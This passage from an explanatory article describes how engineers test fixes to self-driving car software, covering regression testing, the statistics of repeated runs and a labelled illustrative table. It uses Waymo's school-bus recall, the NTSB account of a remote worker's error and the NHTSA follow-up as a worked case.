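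Stopping also causes problems for people who are nowhere near the gnome. Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) mentions several reports of self-driving cars halting in the road, some near emergency vehicles.

### How to check a repair

After engineers install a fix, they need to test the car on the cases it failed, new objects of the same kind, and everything it handled correctly before. Rerunning the last group to look for new faults is called regression testing.

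Each scene the old software failed needs several runs with both the old software and the new. If a car hits the child dummy in 30 per cent of runs of a scene, a useless repair will still pass a single rerun 70 per cent of the time. Suppose the old software fails 6 of 20 runs and the new software fails none of 20. If the repair made no difference, all six failures would fall among the old software's runs only about 1 per cent of the time. With three failures before and none after, that chance rises to 12 per cent, so the evidence is too weak to rely on.

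New objects show whether the repair is general. The invented results below are for a detector that engineers have retrained to find crouching children.

| Test | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Crouching children in the scenes that failed | 40 of 100 missed | 2 of 100 missed |
| Different crouching children in new places | 38 of 100 missed | 24 of 100 missed |
| Standing children and adults | 3 of 300 missed | 4 of 300 missed |
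| Gnomes at the kerb, close and plainly ornaments | 2 hard stops in 100 | 17 hard stops in 100 |

The second row shows that most of the large improvement in the first was specific to the old scenes. The one extra miss in the third row is well within what chance would produce. The loss in the last row is real, and the company would have to reduce it before releasing the software.

When engineers run enough regression tests, some results will seem worse by chance. If they compare 200 groups of scenes and flag any decline that chance would produce 5 per cent of the time, they should expect about ten flags from a change that did no harm. They can retest the flagged groups on new scenes and investigate the ones that decline again.

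### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the most instructive public case, Waymo's cars were passing school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing or their stop arms out, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The cars had usually slowed or stopped first but, according to the recall, set off again too soon. The fault was in how the cars behaved, not in recognising a small object, but a repair for misjudging a child at the kerb would be just as hard to check.

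According to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA, the fault began with software first released on 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this kind of trouble before. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car could drive on to clear the road. A regression test would have had to include a long wait at a stopped school bus to catch the fault.

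The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then passed it while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The fix made cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. Waymo counted 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It filed the recall, number 25E-084, on 10 December.

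The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading students. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still extended.

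The November fix may have worked as intended here, because the car waited for the remote worker's answer before setting off. But the worker, who provided a second opinion on a doubtful label, was wrong, so the outcome was the same. A test that reran only the September failures could have passed every time and still missed this one, unless it included the remote worker as part of the system.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. A rule that judged the scene by what nearby drivers were doing, as in the commonsense study, could also have led the car to make the same mistake.

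On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, when the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total count is hidden in the public filing and that a query is not a finding against the company.

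Without the total number of incidents and their dates, knowing that most came after the fix doesn't show whether it helped. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 in the two months before the fix was complete and 60 in the eight school months after it. The rate would have fallen from 20 a month to 7.5. If the fleet also drove more miles near schools in the second period, the rate per bus encountered would have fallen further. Even so, 60 incidents after a repair would mean something was still wrong.

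Waymo's reply, that its cars have had no citations since March, is also incomplete. A car is cited only if someone records it and someone writes the ticket, and the September incident that Waymo lists as its first drew no citation. It would be more useful to know the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars passed illegally each month, and the cause of each case. The causes would separate any remaining cases of the original fault from wrong answers by remote workers and from faults nobody has yet described.

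Waymo issued two more recalls on 30 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Nothing published so far links the hand-signal fault to the school-bus one, but in both, a car stops correctly and then sets off too early. Engineers repairing either fault should test other situations where the car should keep waiting, such as when a crossing guard has a hand raised or a toddler has sat down in the road.
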